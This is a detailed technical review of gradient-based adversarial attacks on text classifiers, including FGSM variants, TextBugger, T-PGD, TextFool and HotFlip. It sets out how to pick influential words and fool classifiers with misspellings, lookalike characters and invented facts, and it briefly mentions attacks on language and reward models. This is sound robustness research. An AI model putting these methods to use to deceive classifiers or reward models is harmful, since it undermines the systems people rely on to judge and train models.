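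The fluency scores, which favour the proportional version throughout, are suspect. On the yelp50 LSTM, that version's fluency score improved from −17.7 to −9.3 as the attack grew stronger, while its BLEU fell from 29.1 to 4.6. The texts probably did not become more readable as the original wording disappeared. Xu and colleagues had already rejected another automatic fluency measure because it rated the proportional version's word salad as very acceptable.

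Even the better version did badly compared with other attacks. HotFlip, which picks replacements by their signed edit scores, brought the yelp50 LSTM to 92.5% accuracy with a BLEU of 92.6. Xu and colleagues conclude that mapping altered embeddings directly to words is unworkable for language.

### FGSM as a baseline for TextBugger

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses the sign version as a baseline for its own attack, which misspells influential words or swaps them for similar ones. It tests both on film reviews from IMDB, which average 216 words, and from Rotten Tomatoes (MR), which average 32. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

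| Classifier | Data | Random words | FGSM and nearest word | DeepFool and nearest word | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MR | 2.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 92.7 |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 2.7 | 41.1 | 30.0 | 95.2 |
| CNN | MR | 1.5 | 25.7 | 28.5 | 85.1 |
| CNN | IMDB | 1.3 | 36.2 | 23.9 | 90.5 |
| LSTM | MR | 1.8 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 80.2 |
| LSTM | IMDB | 0.8 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 86.7 |

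FGSM changed only 4.3 to 10.6% of the words but succeeded at least 13 times as often as modifying a random 10% of them. Some of the gradient's information evidently remains after taking the sign and projecting to the nearest word. TextBugger changed a similar share of words and succeeded more than twice as often as FGSM, but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of discarding magnitudes, because TextBugger can also misspell words. A misspelling usually turns a word into one the classifier doesn't know, which removes the word's influence, whereas the nearest-word search can only return words in the vocabulary.

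Comparing FGSM with DeepFool gives an indirect comparison of the two kinds of step. For a linear classifier with two labels, the shortest path to the boundary follows the gradient with its magnitudes intact. Contrary to what one would expect from the formula above, FGSM beat DeepFool in four of the six cases, including all three on IMDB. However, the attacks took steps of different lengths, and DeepFool is designed to go no further than the boundary, so the projection to the nearest word may have undone more of its changes.

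These results are also hard to reconcile with those of Xu and colleagues, who could lower accuracy by only a few points before the text became incoherent. Differences in step size or classifiers could explain this, but neither paper investigates it.

Li and colleagues found another problem with the projection, which affects both versions of the step. In some embeddings, the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better", because the two words occur in the same contexts. Replacing one with the other reverses the opinion in a review, so it is not an error for a classifier to change its label in response.

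### Changing one word at a time

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, attribute the word salad to treating every word as equally vulnerable and replacing them all at once. To avoid it, they describe replacing words one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable, and stopping as soon as the label changes. Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019) do this in their attack, using substitutes from the nearest-word search.

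Xu and colleagues included that attack in their 2020 comparison, which shows the effect of replacing fewer words. On rt, it reduced accuracy to 65.4% with a BLEU of 67.2, compared with BLEU scores of 4.9 and 25.3 for the two versions that replace every word. On the yelp50 LSTM, its BLEU was 64.7 and accuracy was 91.7%. Much of the damage to the text therefore comes from the number of words replaced. The rest of the gap to HotFlip's BLEU of 92.6 may come from the choice of substitutes, though the two attacks also search differently.

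The remedy sacrifices FGSM's main attraction, its speed. In the strongest attacks on yelp200, the one-at-a-time method took 13.8 seconds per review, while HotFlip took 0.6. But the one-at-a-time method's texts fooled a separate BERT classifier more often than those of the other two attacks in that test. BERT is a transformer, the type of network that replaced LSTMs for most language tasks.

### Accumulating small steps before choosing words

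Other researchers still took the gradient step in embedding space but replaced the nearest-word search. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) takes a single FGSM step and passes the altered vectors to a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct text from them. *TextGrad* (2022) uses projected gradient descent to choose together which positions to change and which words to put there, with an extra term in the cost that penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) also applies this iterated image attack to BERT.

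*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for this approach. Its attack, T-PGD, applies projected gradient descent to the embeddings to avoid relying on one linear estimate for a long step. If the text hasn't changed after a step, the attack continues from the altered embeddings, so the small changes add up until a different word appears. If the new word doesn't fool the classifier, the attack still continues from the altered embeddings rather than restarting from the new word's vector.

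T-PGD turns the vectors back into text using the part of BERT that predicts a missing word from its context. The choice of word therefore depends on the surrounding sentence as well as on distance. The cost includes a penalty for differing from the original text, and a filter removes antonyms, which rules out some pairs like "worst" and "better".

T-PGD divides the gradient for the whole text by its Euclidean length and multiplies the result by a fixed step size, instead of taking the gradient's sign. This discards the gradient's overall magnitude but keeps the relative magnitudes, so more influential words move further. Yuan and colleagues did not test a sign step in its place, so their results don't show how much the relative magnitudes contribute.

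They tested the attack on sentiment, news and inference tasks, using 1,000 correctly classified texts per task. The targets were BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, four transformers from 2018 and 2019. The gradients came from a separate BERT model, and the attacker saw only the target's labels. T-PGD succeeded on 93.6 to 99.3% of texts and had the highest success rate in all 12 combinations of task and target, although its lead in one was 0.03 points. On the sentiment task against XLNet, it changed about 15% of the words.

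To test how much of this success depends on the gradient, Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps on the sentiment task with random noise of the same mean and variance. The success rate fell from 94–97% to 47–57%, and the texts were less similar to the originals. The gradient's direction helps, but an attacker could still turn about half of the texts into successful attacks without it by repeatedly altering the vectors at random and decoding the result.

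Removing the penalty for straying from the original raised the success rate to between 99 and 100%, but made the texts less grammatical and less similar to the originals. Even with the penalty, human judges identified the correct sentiment in only 68% of T-PGD's texts, compared with 92% of the originals, so some attacks had probably changed the meaning.

T-PGD also takes much more computation than FGSM. Against XLNet, it queried the target 211 times per text on average, more than twice as often as TextFooler, a black-box attack. Limiting it to 500 steps per attempt cut this to about 90 queries and lowered its success rate from 97% to 89%.

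## Using gradient magnitude to find influential phrases

The attacks on word vectors use the gradient to choose new words. Liang and colleagues (2017, published at IJCAI 2018) use it mainly to find the phrases that most influence the classifier. A person then inserts, modifies or removes phrases. A human editor can keep the sentences grammatical and on topic, which a nearest-word search can't, but the attack works only if the gradient's magnitude correctly identifies the influential phrases.

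### The argument from images

Liang and colleagues support their use of gradient magnitude with an experiment that applied FGSM to only some of an image's inputs. Changing the 4,000 inputs with the largest gradient magnitudes, 2.66% of the total, changed the label, but changing the 40,000 with the smallest magnitudes did not. They concluded that pixels with larger gradients contribute more to the current classification, and that FGSM discards this information by changing every pixel by the same amount.

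The first-order estimate predicts this result because each pixel's contribution is proportional to its gradient magnitude. The demonstration covers only one image and has no comparison with 4,000 randomly chosen pixels. It also uses the sign to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel. It therefore supports using magnitude to choose where to make a change, but it doesn't show that an attacker can ignore the sign. Liang and colleagues use the magnitude alone when they search for influential phrases in text.

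### Where the name TextFool comes from

The name probably comes from *textfool*, an unrelated program by Bogdan Kulynych that replaces words with synonyms. Its demonstration attacks a classifier that predicts the gender of a tweet's author. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms lists the program's creation date as 1 May 2017, soon after Liang and colleagues posted their paper. According to its documentation, the program has no relationship to that paper.

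Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, nevertheless described the program as written "along these ideas", and they appear to have been the first to call Liang and colleagues' attack TextFool. They probably took the name from Kulynych's demonstration, since one of their two experiments used the same Twitter gender data. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey and Gao and Oates's *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) also called the attack TextFool.

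The survey lists TextFool among the attacks based on FGSM but notes that it uses the gradient's magnitude instead of its sign. The survey's summary table wrongly gives TextFool the same kind of perturbation limit as FGSM, a maximum change to each input number. TextFool has no such limit, since changing any character moves inputs across their whole range.

TextFooler is a different attack from TextFool. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for attackers who can't see the gradient. It deletes each word in turn to find the important ones, then automatically replaces them with words of similar meaning. The two attacks are easy to confuse, especially since a draft of the same paper, *TextFool*, used that name for TextFooler.

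### The two classifiers

Liang and colleagues mainly targeted the character-level network of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun. It has six convolutional layers, which detect patterns in short runs of characters, and then three fully connected layers, which produce a confidence for each label. Its data came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, with 560,000 training texts and 70,000 test texts in 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film.

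The other target was a word-level convolutional network that followed Yoon Kim's 2014 design and represented each word as an embedding. Liang and colleagues attacked it on film reviews (MR), product reviews (CR) and a collection of opinion texts (MPQA), each with two labels. Both targets were designs that predate transformers, so the results are limited to classifiers of that period.

### From hot characters to hot phrases

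For the character-level network, Liang and colleagues find a class's influential phrases as follows:

1. For each training text in the class, use backpropagation to compute the derivatives of the cost on that class with respect to every component of every character's one-hot vector.
2. Take the 50 characters whose vectors contain the components with the largest magnitudes. These are the hot characters.
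3. Call a word hot if it contains at least three hot characters.
4. Join adjacent hot words into a phrase. A hot word with no hot neighbour forms a phrase by itself.
5. Count how often each phrase turns up across the class. The most frequent ones are the class's hot training phrases (HTPs).

The top HTP for Building is "historic", which the procedure found in 7,279 of the class's 40,000 training texts, or about 18%. The HTPs for Company include "company", "founded" and "entertainment", and those for Film include "action", "movie" and "directed by".

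Applying steps 1 to 4 to the single text under attack, using the cost on its current label, gives its hot sample phrases (HSPs). In a description of the film *Maisie*, "comedy film property" is an HSP. The network labels a description of a television drama about Edward VIII as Film, and the only HSP in that description is "seven-part British television series". An attacker uses the HTPs of the target class as material to insert, and the HSPs of the text to decide where to insert it and what to modify or remove.

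Taking the same number of characters from each text prevents doubtful predictions, which have much larger derivatives than confident ones, from dominating the count.

Because the number of hot characters is fixed, a word is more likely to count as hot in a short text than in a long one. The motorcycle description that Liang and colleagues used to test FGSM has only 86 characters, including spaces, so 50 hot characters would cover more than half of it. Even if they were scattered at random, about four in five six-letter words would contain at least three, enough to count as hot. In a text of 500 characters, random scattering would make only 4% of eight-letter words hot. Longer words are also more likely to be hot by chance. In the same 500-character text, the probability is 11% for a twelve-letter word and 0.4% for a four-letter word.

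Some published phrases break the rule, so it can't be the whole procedure. The list for Building includes "is", and "directed by" includes "by", though neither word has three letters. Perhaps the program also counted neighbouring spaces, or joined short words to hot words. An earlier version of the paper took the top 100 characters instead of 50 and reported the same count for "historic", 7,279, so it is unclear which setting produced that count. Samanta and Mehta complained that the paper did not explain its heuristics clearly.

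In the word-level version, each word has its own embedding and therefore its own gradient, so Liang and colleagues identify hot words without first looking for hot characters.

### Words that count against the label

To select important words, an attacker who can inspect the gradients has to reduce each word's many derivatives to one number. If that number is unsigned, it doesn't show whether the word supports or opposes the label. Jin and colleagues nevertheless call this selection "trivial" for such an attacker.

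In the published lists for product reviews, "not" is the top HTP for Negative and the seventh for Positive. The top ten for Positive are "great", "easy", "good", "excellent", "best", "nice", "not", "love", "awesome" and "pleased". For Negative they are "not", "problem", "no", "problems", "slow", "too", "annoying", "flaw", "useless" and "little". An attacker who inserted "not" into a negative review to make the classifier label it Positive might well strengthen the Negative classification instead.

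The effect of "not" also depends on its context. A positive review in the same data describes a music player's charging time as "not too long at all", where "not" turns a complaint into a compliment, while in "not good" it does the reverse. The procedure counts both uses in the same way, so an attacker can't tell from a high count which of them made the word influential.

### What counting over a class adds

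Apart from "not", every word in the Positive list is clearly favourable, although the procedure never looked at a sign. Counting over the class explains most of this. If a phrase appears at most once per text, its count is

count = texts in the class that contain the phrase × share of those texts in which it is hot

The share depends on the magnitudes, but the number of texts also gives some information about direction. In descriptions of buildings, phrases that a classifier treats as evidence for Building tend to be common, and phrases that it treats as evidence for another class tend to be rare. If "historic" occurred in 8,000 Building texts and "album" in 100, and each was hot in 90% of them, their counts would be 7,200 and 90. "Album" would be far from the top of the list even if it had the larger gradient every time it appeared.

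This substitute for the sign fails for words that are common in every class. A word such as "is" or "not" occurs in so many texts that it can reach the top of a list even if it is hot in only a small share of them. Liang and colleagues rank phrases by their count within one class and don't compare counts across classes. Such a comparison would show that "not" is hot for both labels. Counting also misses rare phrases that would be very effective, because a phrase found in 50 texts can't have a count above 50.

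Counting can't help with HSPs because they come from a single text, which can easily contain words that oppose its label. When Liang and colleagues blanked the first "Edward" in the television description, the network's confidence in Film rose from 95.5% to 98.2%. An attacker who chose which words to remove by magnitude alone could pick such a word and increase the network's confidence in the original label.

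### Signed alternatives

The attacker can avoid this mistake by using the signs of the derivatives, which backpropagation computes along with their magnitudes. In the description of *Maisie*, the derivatives of the cost for the label Film with respect to the letters i and l in "film" are both negative, so both letters support the label, and blanking them would raise the cost by an estimated 0.051. Adding the estimated changes for all the letters of a word gives the word a signed score without another backward pass.

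Liang and colleagues recognise the problem in their conclusion. They suggest layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for a label back through the network and gives each word a positive or negative share. They expect it could identify both HTPs and HSPs but did not test it.

Samanta and Mehta use a signed score in an attack that otherwise borrows much from TextFool. Their classifier takes word counts as input, so the cost has one derivative per word. They score each word by the negative of its derivative, which estimates how much the cost would rise if one occurrence of the word were removed, and edit the highest-scoring words first. Words that count as evidence against the label have negative scores and come last.

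On film reviews, Samanta and Mehta's attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%, while their implementation of TextFool lowered it only to 74.13%. They reported finding adversarial versions of 90.64% of the reviews, compared with 0.64% for TextFool. This difference is weak evidence for the value of using the gradient's sign. Samanta and Mehta concede that their version of TextFool may not be exact, and it automates edits that Liang and colleagues left to a person. Their own attack could also insert words typical of the opposite opinion within a film's genre. Without those words, it succeeded on 42.76% of the reviews.

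### Characters that are not in the text

In the character-level version, a character can be hot because of the derivative for a different character. Of the 70 derivatives at each position, at most one belongs to the character in the text. Suppose the text has an e at a position where the derivative for e is 0 and the derivative for z is 3. The e becomes a hot character because of the derivative for z. To first order, blanking the e would not change the cost, while replacing it with z would raise the cost by an estimated 3.

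A position like this is useful to an attacker who wants to modify a word but can mislead one who wants to remove it. Such positions also weaken the case for HTPs, because a phrase could be hot in many Building texts without being evidence for Building. Ranking characters by the derivative for the character present at each position would avoid this problem.

It is hard to tell how often absent characters determine the choice. Two positions change when "film" becomes "flim", and at both, the letter in the text has a larger derivative than its replacement, for the cost on Film and the cost on Company. But Liang and colleagues list only those two letters at each position, and any of the other 68 characters could have a larger derivative.

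The word-level version doesn't have this problem, because the gradient there belongs to the embedding of the word in the text. But it still matters whether magnitude is measured by the largest component or by the length. For example, two words might have two-dimensional embeddings with gradients (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0). The second has the larger component, but the first is longer, at 0.99 compared with 0.9. Rotating the embedding space by 45 degrees, and adjusting the network's first layer to match, would leave every prediction unchanged but turn the gradients into (0.99, 0) and (0.64, −0.64). The first word would then have the larger component. Length is the safer measure for embeddings because the rotation doesn't change it.

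## Inserting, modifying and removing phrases

With TextFool, the attacker can insert HTPs of the target class, misspell words in the text's HSPs, or remove words from them. Liang and colleagues aimed each attack at a particular wrong label, whereas FGSM in its basic form only moves an input away from its current one. Their main examples against the character-level network were:

| Operation | Edit | Label before | Label after |
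|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one word | "historic" in a description of a stock exchange | Company, 99.7% | Building, 88.6% |
| Insert a true fact | A note that a record label is a company | Album, 99.9% | Company, 94.0% |
| Insert an invented fact | A film appearance for a light aircraft | Means of Transportation, 99.9% | Film, 90.2% |
| Modify | "film" becomes "flim" | Film, 99.6% | Company, 99.0% |
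| Remove | "British" dropped from a description of a television drama | Film, 95.5% | Film, 60.5% |

### Inserting phrases of the target class

The simplest insertion is a single word. The network labelled a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange as Company, and the description's HSP was "principal stock exchange of Uganda. It was founded". Liang and colleagues inserted "historic", the top HTP for Building, directly before this phrase, and the label changed to Building. When they inserted it further on instead, before "exchange had just one listing", the label remained Company, with 99.6% confidence.

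They conclude that an attacker should insert HTPs close to an HSP, but they don't explain why the position matters. One likely reason is that the network's convolutional layers detect patterns in short runs of characters. Inserting a word beside the HSP breaks up some of the runs that supported Company and adds one that supports Building. The insertion also shifts all the text on one side by nine places (eight letters and a space), which could affect the label by itself. They don't report testing a neutral word of the same length in the same place, such as "national", which would have shown how much of the effect came from the link between "historic" and Building.

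The gradient is less useful for choosing insertions than for choosing the other edits. It shows that "historic" was influential in thousands of Building texts, but not how inserting the word will change the cost for this particular text. Unlike HotFlip, TextFool does not estimate an insertion's effect, so the attacker has to run the classifier to measure it.

Most texts need several HTPs, and a string of loose keywords would be easy to notice. Liang and colleagues therefore borrowed ideas from natural-language watermarking, which hides a mark of ownership in a text without changing its meaning. One such technique adds a phrase the text doesn't need. To alter a description of a record by the band Big Bang, they searched the web for the name of the label, YG Entertainment, together with combinations of Company HTPs. Within a few tries, they found a suitable fact on Wikipedia and inserted it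 after the label's name: "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea", which contains the HTPs "entertainment", "company" and "founded".

If the attacker can't find a suitable fact, they can invent one, which Liang and colleagues call a forged fact. They build it from real people or things and reject any that a web search could disprove. In their 2017 draft, a two-seat aircraft called the Lionceau "has appeared in an American action movie directed by Ron Howard", and the network labelled the description as Film with 82.4% confidence. The version published in 2018 has a romantic movie and Cameron Crowe instead, and the confidence is 90.2%. If both results come from the same network, changing these details raised the confidence by almost eight percentage points, and the attacker would have to find the better details by trial and error.

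Insertions also fooled the word-level network. In a favourable review of *Spider-Man*, Liang and colleagues changed "last summer" to "last boring summer", and the network went from 97.8% confidence in Positive to 90.2% in Negative. In a complaint about a music player, they added a clause about listeners who "might think the design is awesome and amazing", and the network went from 99.7% Negative to 87.3% Positive. A reader can tell from the grammar that neither insertion changes the reviewer's opinion, because "boring" describes the previous summer and the praise for the design is attributed to other people. The network evidently responds to the hot words with little regard for what they describe.

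### Modifying a phrase

For a modification, the attacker looks up common misspellings of the words in an HSP, or replaces letters with similar-looking characters, such as the letter l with the numeral 1. A person can easily read "terrib1e", but a character-level network represents l and 1 as separate symbols with no built-in resemblance. Liang and colleagues took the misspelling "flim" from a published collection and substituted it for only one occurrence of "film" in the description of *Maisie*. The text still contained "films" and ended with "(film)", but the network classified it as Company.

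The attacker checks each candidate against two gradients. The edit should raise the cost on the current label, so that the network becomes less confident in it, and lower the cost on the target label. Replacing "film" with "flim" changes four input components, and the estimated totals given earlier break down as follows:

| Change | Cost on Film | Cost on Company | Company ÷ Film |
|---|---|---|---|
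| Remove i as second letter | +0.019 | −4.62 | −241 |
| Add l as second letter | +0.007 | −1.72 | −243 |
| Remove l as third letter | +0.032 | −7.62 | −240 |
| Add i as third letter | +0.015 | −3.51 | −241 |
| Total | +0.073 | −17.46 | −241 |

All four changes push both costs in the desired direction, so the signs alone show that the estimated total favours the attacker. If some had pushed the wrong way, the attacker would also have needed the magnitudes.

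About 70% of the estimated effect comes from removing the old letters, and the rest comes from adding the new ones. To first order, "flim" works mainly because it breaks up "film", and another misspelling that replaced the same two letters would have the same estimated effect from removing them.

The last column shows how far the size of a derivative can depend on the network's confidence. Liang and colleagues don't calculate these ratios, but they follow from the derivatives in their paper. Suppose only two labels have any real chance, Film with probability p and Company with probability 1 − p, and the cost is the usual negative logarithm of the label's probability. Write s for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which measures how strongly the network favours Film over Company. Then

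- the cost on Film changes by −(1 − p) for each unit of s
- the cost on Company changes by p for each unit of s

The derivative of either cost with respect to an input component is one of these factors times the derivative of s, so the ratio of the two columns must be −p/(1 − p) in every row. At exactly 99.6% confidence, this ratio is −249. The observed ratios of −240 to −243 correspond to a confidence of about 99.59%, which rounds to the published figure. The close match suggests that nearly all of the remaining 0.4% of the probability was already on Company.

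The estimates for the two costs were far from the actual changes, but the estimate for s was much closer. Dividing the Company total by p gives an estimated fall of 17.5 in s. The actual value fell by at least 10.1, from about +5.5 to −4.6 or lower. The gradient overestimated the effect by a factor of at most 1.7, so the estimate was fairly accurate for an edit that swaps two whole letters. An attacker who wants to compare derivatives from different texts should use the derivatives of s, because the factors p and 1 − p do not distort them.

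The check on the target label was also redundant for this text. Any edit that raised the estimated cost on Film had to lower it on Company, because each column is a negative multiple of the other. The check matters when the target is not the runner-up. Suppose a network gives a text 99% for Means of Transportation, 0.9% for Building and almost nothing for Album, and the attacker's target is Album. An edit that favours Building will raise the cost on Means of Transportation, but it may not lower the cost on Album.

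With the word-level network, Liang and colleagues paraphrased a phrase instead of misspelling it. Their example swaps "different from" and "not" in a sentence about composers and artists, presumably putting in "not", the top HTP for Negative. The label changes from 83.9% Positive to 92.0% Negative. "The composer is not the artist" means almost the same as "the composer is different from the artist", but it contains a word the network often associates with complaints.

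### Removing a phrase

Removing words takes away support for the current label. Deleting an entire HSP would often destroy the meaning, so Liang and colleagues removed only inessential words such as adjectives and adverbs. Under this rule, the most influential words often have to stay. In the description of the television drama, the HSP is "seven-part British television series". Blanking "television" lowered the network's confidence in Film from 95.5% to 53.3%, more than blanking any other word. But a reader needs that word to know what the text describes, so Liang and colleagues removed "British" instead.

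The confidence was 60.5% after deleting "British" and 68.6% after replacing it with blanks of the same length. The eight-point difference must come from closing the gap, which moves the neighbouring characters.

Removing a word also gives the attacker no control over which label gains confidence. With 14 classes, the lost confidence may go to a class other than the target, or spread over several and leave the original label with the highest score, whereas with two classes it can only go to the other one. This may be why a single removal was enough to change the label in one of the word-level examples. Liang and colleagues cut "promotion of world security" from a list of policy aims, which changed the label from 87.8% Objective to 69.3% Subjective but also removed some of the text's content.

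### Combining the operations

Liang and colleagues usually had to combine operations because one alone would have required too many edits. In their example, the network labelled a description of three parkways in Boston as Building with 83.7% confidence. They inserted a forged fact, modified one hot phrase and removed another, and the label changed to Means of Transportation. The forged fact places vehicles at the site without changing what the site is. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* reprints it: "Some exhibitions of Navy aircrafts were held here."

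Separately, the three edits lowered the confidence in Building by 27.3, 17.5 and 10.1 points, so none of them changed the label. If their effects on the log-odds of Building had added up, the three together would have lowered the confidence to about 21%. But the published confidence in Means of Transportation is 95.7% in the example and 88.7% in the list of results for what appears to be the same case, which leaves at most 11.3% for Building. The edits apparently reinforced one another, which an attacker who scored each edit separately would have missed.

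### The 26 published cases

The evidence that TextFool can reach any label consists of 26 altered texts. Liang and colleagues picked one description of a vehicle at random and altered it 13 times, once for each of the other classes. They then picked one text from each of those 13 classes and changed its label to a single other class. All 26 attempts succeeded. The network's confidence averaged 98.1% in the original label and 84.7% in the new one. The changes averaged 2.5 inserted HTPs, 1.0 modified HSPs and 0.6 removed HSPs per text.

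These averages hide a large difference between the two groups:

| Average per case | One text, 13 target classes | 13 texts, one target each |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the target | 80.3% | 89.0% |
| Insertions | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Modifications | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Removals | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The attacks on the single text had to reach every class, including ones with no obvious connection to vehicles. They needed more than twice as many edits and ended with lower confidence. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the targets for the other 13 texts. If they chose the easiest-looking ones, the right-hand column shows what an attacker can do when free to pick any wrong label, and the left-hand column is the better guide to an attack with a fixed target. But that column is based on one text, which may have been unusually easy or hard to alter.

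Insertion was the most common operation, appearing in 24 of the 26 cases and as the only operation in six of them. "Flim" is the only case that used modification alone. One case used only a removal, which took a text from 84.6% confidence in its original class to 94.2% in Means of Transportation. The original confidence was unusually low, but a single removal can evidently have a larger effect than it did in the television example.

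The 26 cases don't establish a success rate, because Liang and colleagues set no limit on edits or attempts and did not apply the attack to a test set and count the failures. Each altered text took about 15 minutes, so 1,000 texts would have taken 250 hours, and the full DBpedia test set of 70,000 about two years of continuous work.

A later survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, lists a success rate of 84.7% for TextFool, next to 74.32% for DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that misspells important words, and 99.01% for iAdv-Text, an attack on word embeddings. But the 84.7% is the network's average confidence in the target label. A confidence of 60% in the wrong label would have counted as a complete success but lowered this average, so the figure cannot be meaningfully compared with the other two.

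### Automating the edits

Samanta and Mehta's attack from 2017 does without the human editor. It also removes, adds and replaces words, but a fixed set of rules decides which edit to make:

1. Record the classifier's current label for the text.
2. Give each word a signed score, the negative of its cost derivative, and sort the words from highest to lowest.
3. Take the highest-scoring word not yet considered. If it is an adverb with a high score, remove it.
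4. Otherwise, collect candidate words and pick the one with the lowest score.
5. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate in front of it. Otherwise, replace the original word with the candidate.
6. Stop if the label has changed. If not, return to step 3.

The algorithm chooses between edits by part of speech and never tests grammar, although Zhang and colleagues describe the insertion in step 5 as a fallback for removals that break the grammar.

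The candidates come from three sources. The first is synonyms, such as "nice" or "decent" for "good". The second is typos that are also English words, such as "god" or "goods", because a spell checker would flag any others. The third is genre words, which are typical of the opposite opinion across all reviews but of the review's own opinion within its genre. Samanta and Mehta give the example of "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but criticism of a horror film. Adding it to a negative review of a horror film could make the classifier rate the review more favourably while a reader still took the word as a complaint. A genre word can replace another word only if both are the same part of speech.

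The classifier's inputs are word counts, so even a word that doesn't appear in the text has a derivative, and therefore a score. If C(w) is the score of the old word and C(v) is the score of its candidate replacement, the signed edit score for the replacement is C(w) − C(v).

Choosing the old word before looking at the candidates can waste edits. Suppose the top word has a score of 0.8 and its best candidate scores 0.7, while the next word has a score of 0.5 and its best candidate scores −0.6. The estimated gains are 0.1 and 1.1. The algorithm makes the weaker edit first, even if the stronger one would have changed the label on its own. Choosing greedily in this order therefore can't guarantee the fewest possible changes, although Samanta and Mehta describe the procedure that way.

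The rule for adverbs is also risky. They justify it by saying that adverbs mostly add emphasis and that a sentence often stays grammatical without them. But "not" and "never" are usually classed as adverbs too, and removing either can reverse a sentence's meaning. Adding an adverb can be just as harmful. They argue that "extremely" turns "The movie was fair" from a neutral remark into a negative one. If so, the edit changed the correct label.

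On film reviews, the attack changed 90.64% of the labels, but accuracy fell only to 32.55% (57.31% without the genre words), possibly because the algorithm starts from the classifier's own label, whether or not that label is right. With only two labels, changing the label of a misclassified review makes it correct. The published numbers would fit if the attack changed the labels of about 89% of the correctly labelled reviews and 96% of the misclassified ones. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* lists a success rate of 67.45% for this attack, which is 100 minus the final accuracy and probably understates how often the attack worked.

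On tweets labelled by the author's gender, accuracy fell from 63.43% to 50.10%, and the attack changed 58.53% of the labels. For Samanta and Mehta's reconstruction of TextFool, the share of labels changed is given as 0.03. This probably means 3%, since 0.03% of the 2,004 test tweets would be less than one tweet, and the reconstruction lowered accuracy by the equivalent of four tweets. The unrelated program *textfool* has a success rate of about 17% on the same collection of tweets, according to its documentation. The classifiers may differ, but the gap is another reason to doubt that the reconstruction was a fair test of Liang and colleagues' method.

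Without a human editor, the attack can produce ungrammatical text and may change a review's meaning. In a published example, a favourable review of a vampire film, it changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner" and "vicious blood suckers" to "horrible blood suckers". It also cut "interesting" from "an interesting 2 hours", leaving "an 2 hours", although the removal rule covers only adverbs and "interesting" is an adjective. Xu and colleagues warn that changing a single word can alter a text's meaning and its correct label, and "whiner" may have done so here. Samanta and Mehta used a standard language toolkit to measure the similarity between the original and altered reviews, which averaged 0.92 with the genre words and 0.97 without them. One reversed judgement among a hundred words is unlikely to have much effect on a score for the whole review.

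Samanta and Mehta also retrained their film-review classifier on altered training reviews. Its accuracy rose to 78.00% on the original test reviews and from 32.55% to 78.46% on the altered ones. They appear to have tested it on texts altered to fool the old classifier, without attacking the new one. As with training on FGSM images, the result shows resistance to examples made in advance but is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can compute gradients on the retrained classifier.

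Later attacks automate the rewriting with language models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) presents two pipelines that use large language models to write the altered texts, and reports that these texts also fool models not used in the attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives successful examples of word swaps and inserted content against search systems, generative language models and the reward models used to train them. Its gradient-guided swaps tend to produce nonsensical text, while swaps chosen by a model that predicts missing words are much more readable and still succeed.

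## Scoring every replacement by its signed gradient

TextFool and the automated attack by Samanta and Mehta both choose a word to edit before looking for a replacement, so they can miss a better edit elsewhere in the text. HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, compares every possible character replacement at every position. It gives each replacement a signed edit score (the gradient component of the new character minus that of the old one) and makes the edit with the highest score. It therefore uses both the sign and the magnitude of the gradient, but only for changes that produce real characters.

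### Combining edits

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a chain of replacements. A chain of N replacements has Euclidean length √(2N), and HotFlip divides the estimated rise in cost by this length. Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five replacements, so its length is 3.16, compared with 1.41 for a single replacement. The deletion scores higher than a single replacement only if its estimated rise in cost is more than 2.2 times as large.

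Without this division, deletions near the start of long words would often score highest because they change so many components. But the division makes HotFlip rank edits by the rise in cost per unit of distance, whereas an attacker allowed ten edits wants the largest rise per edit. A reader sees deleting a letter as one edit wherever it occurs in the word. In the experiments, about 80% of HotFlip's edits were replacements, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. The division may partly explain the preference for replacements, but Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report results without it.

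HotFlip uses a beam search to combine several edits. With a beam of ten, it applies each of the ten highest-scoring edits to its own copy of the text. It then computes a new gradient for each copy, scores every possible next edit, and keeps the ten best sequences. The new gradients reflect interactions between edits that scores computed from the original text would miss. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 and 20 edits, the search takes roughly 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Evaluating the cost function for every candidate instead would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

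The score of a sequence is the sum of the estimated increases in cost from its edits. Each forward pass gives the true cost of the text so far, but the formula doesn't use it. If the gradient overestimates the effect of an early edit, the sequence keeps its inflated score for the rest of the search.

### Results on news stories and film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that builds a vector for each word from its characters and passes the vectors to an LSTM. They trained it on AG's News, which sorts news stories into four classes (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology), and attacked a tenth of the 7,600 test stories. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters in a story. It was not allowed to turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that would be more likely to change the meaning.

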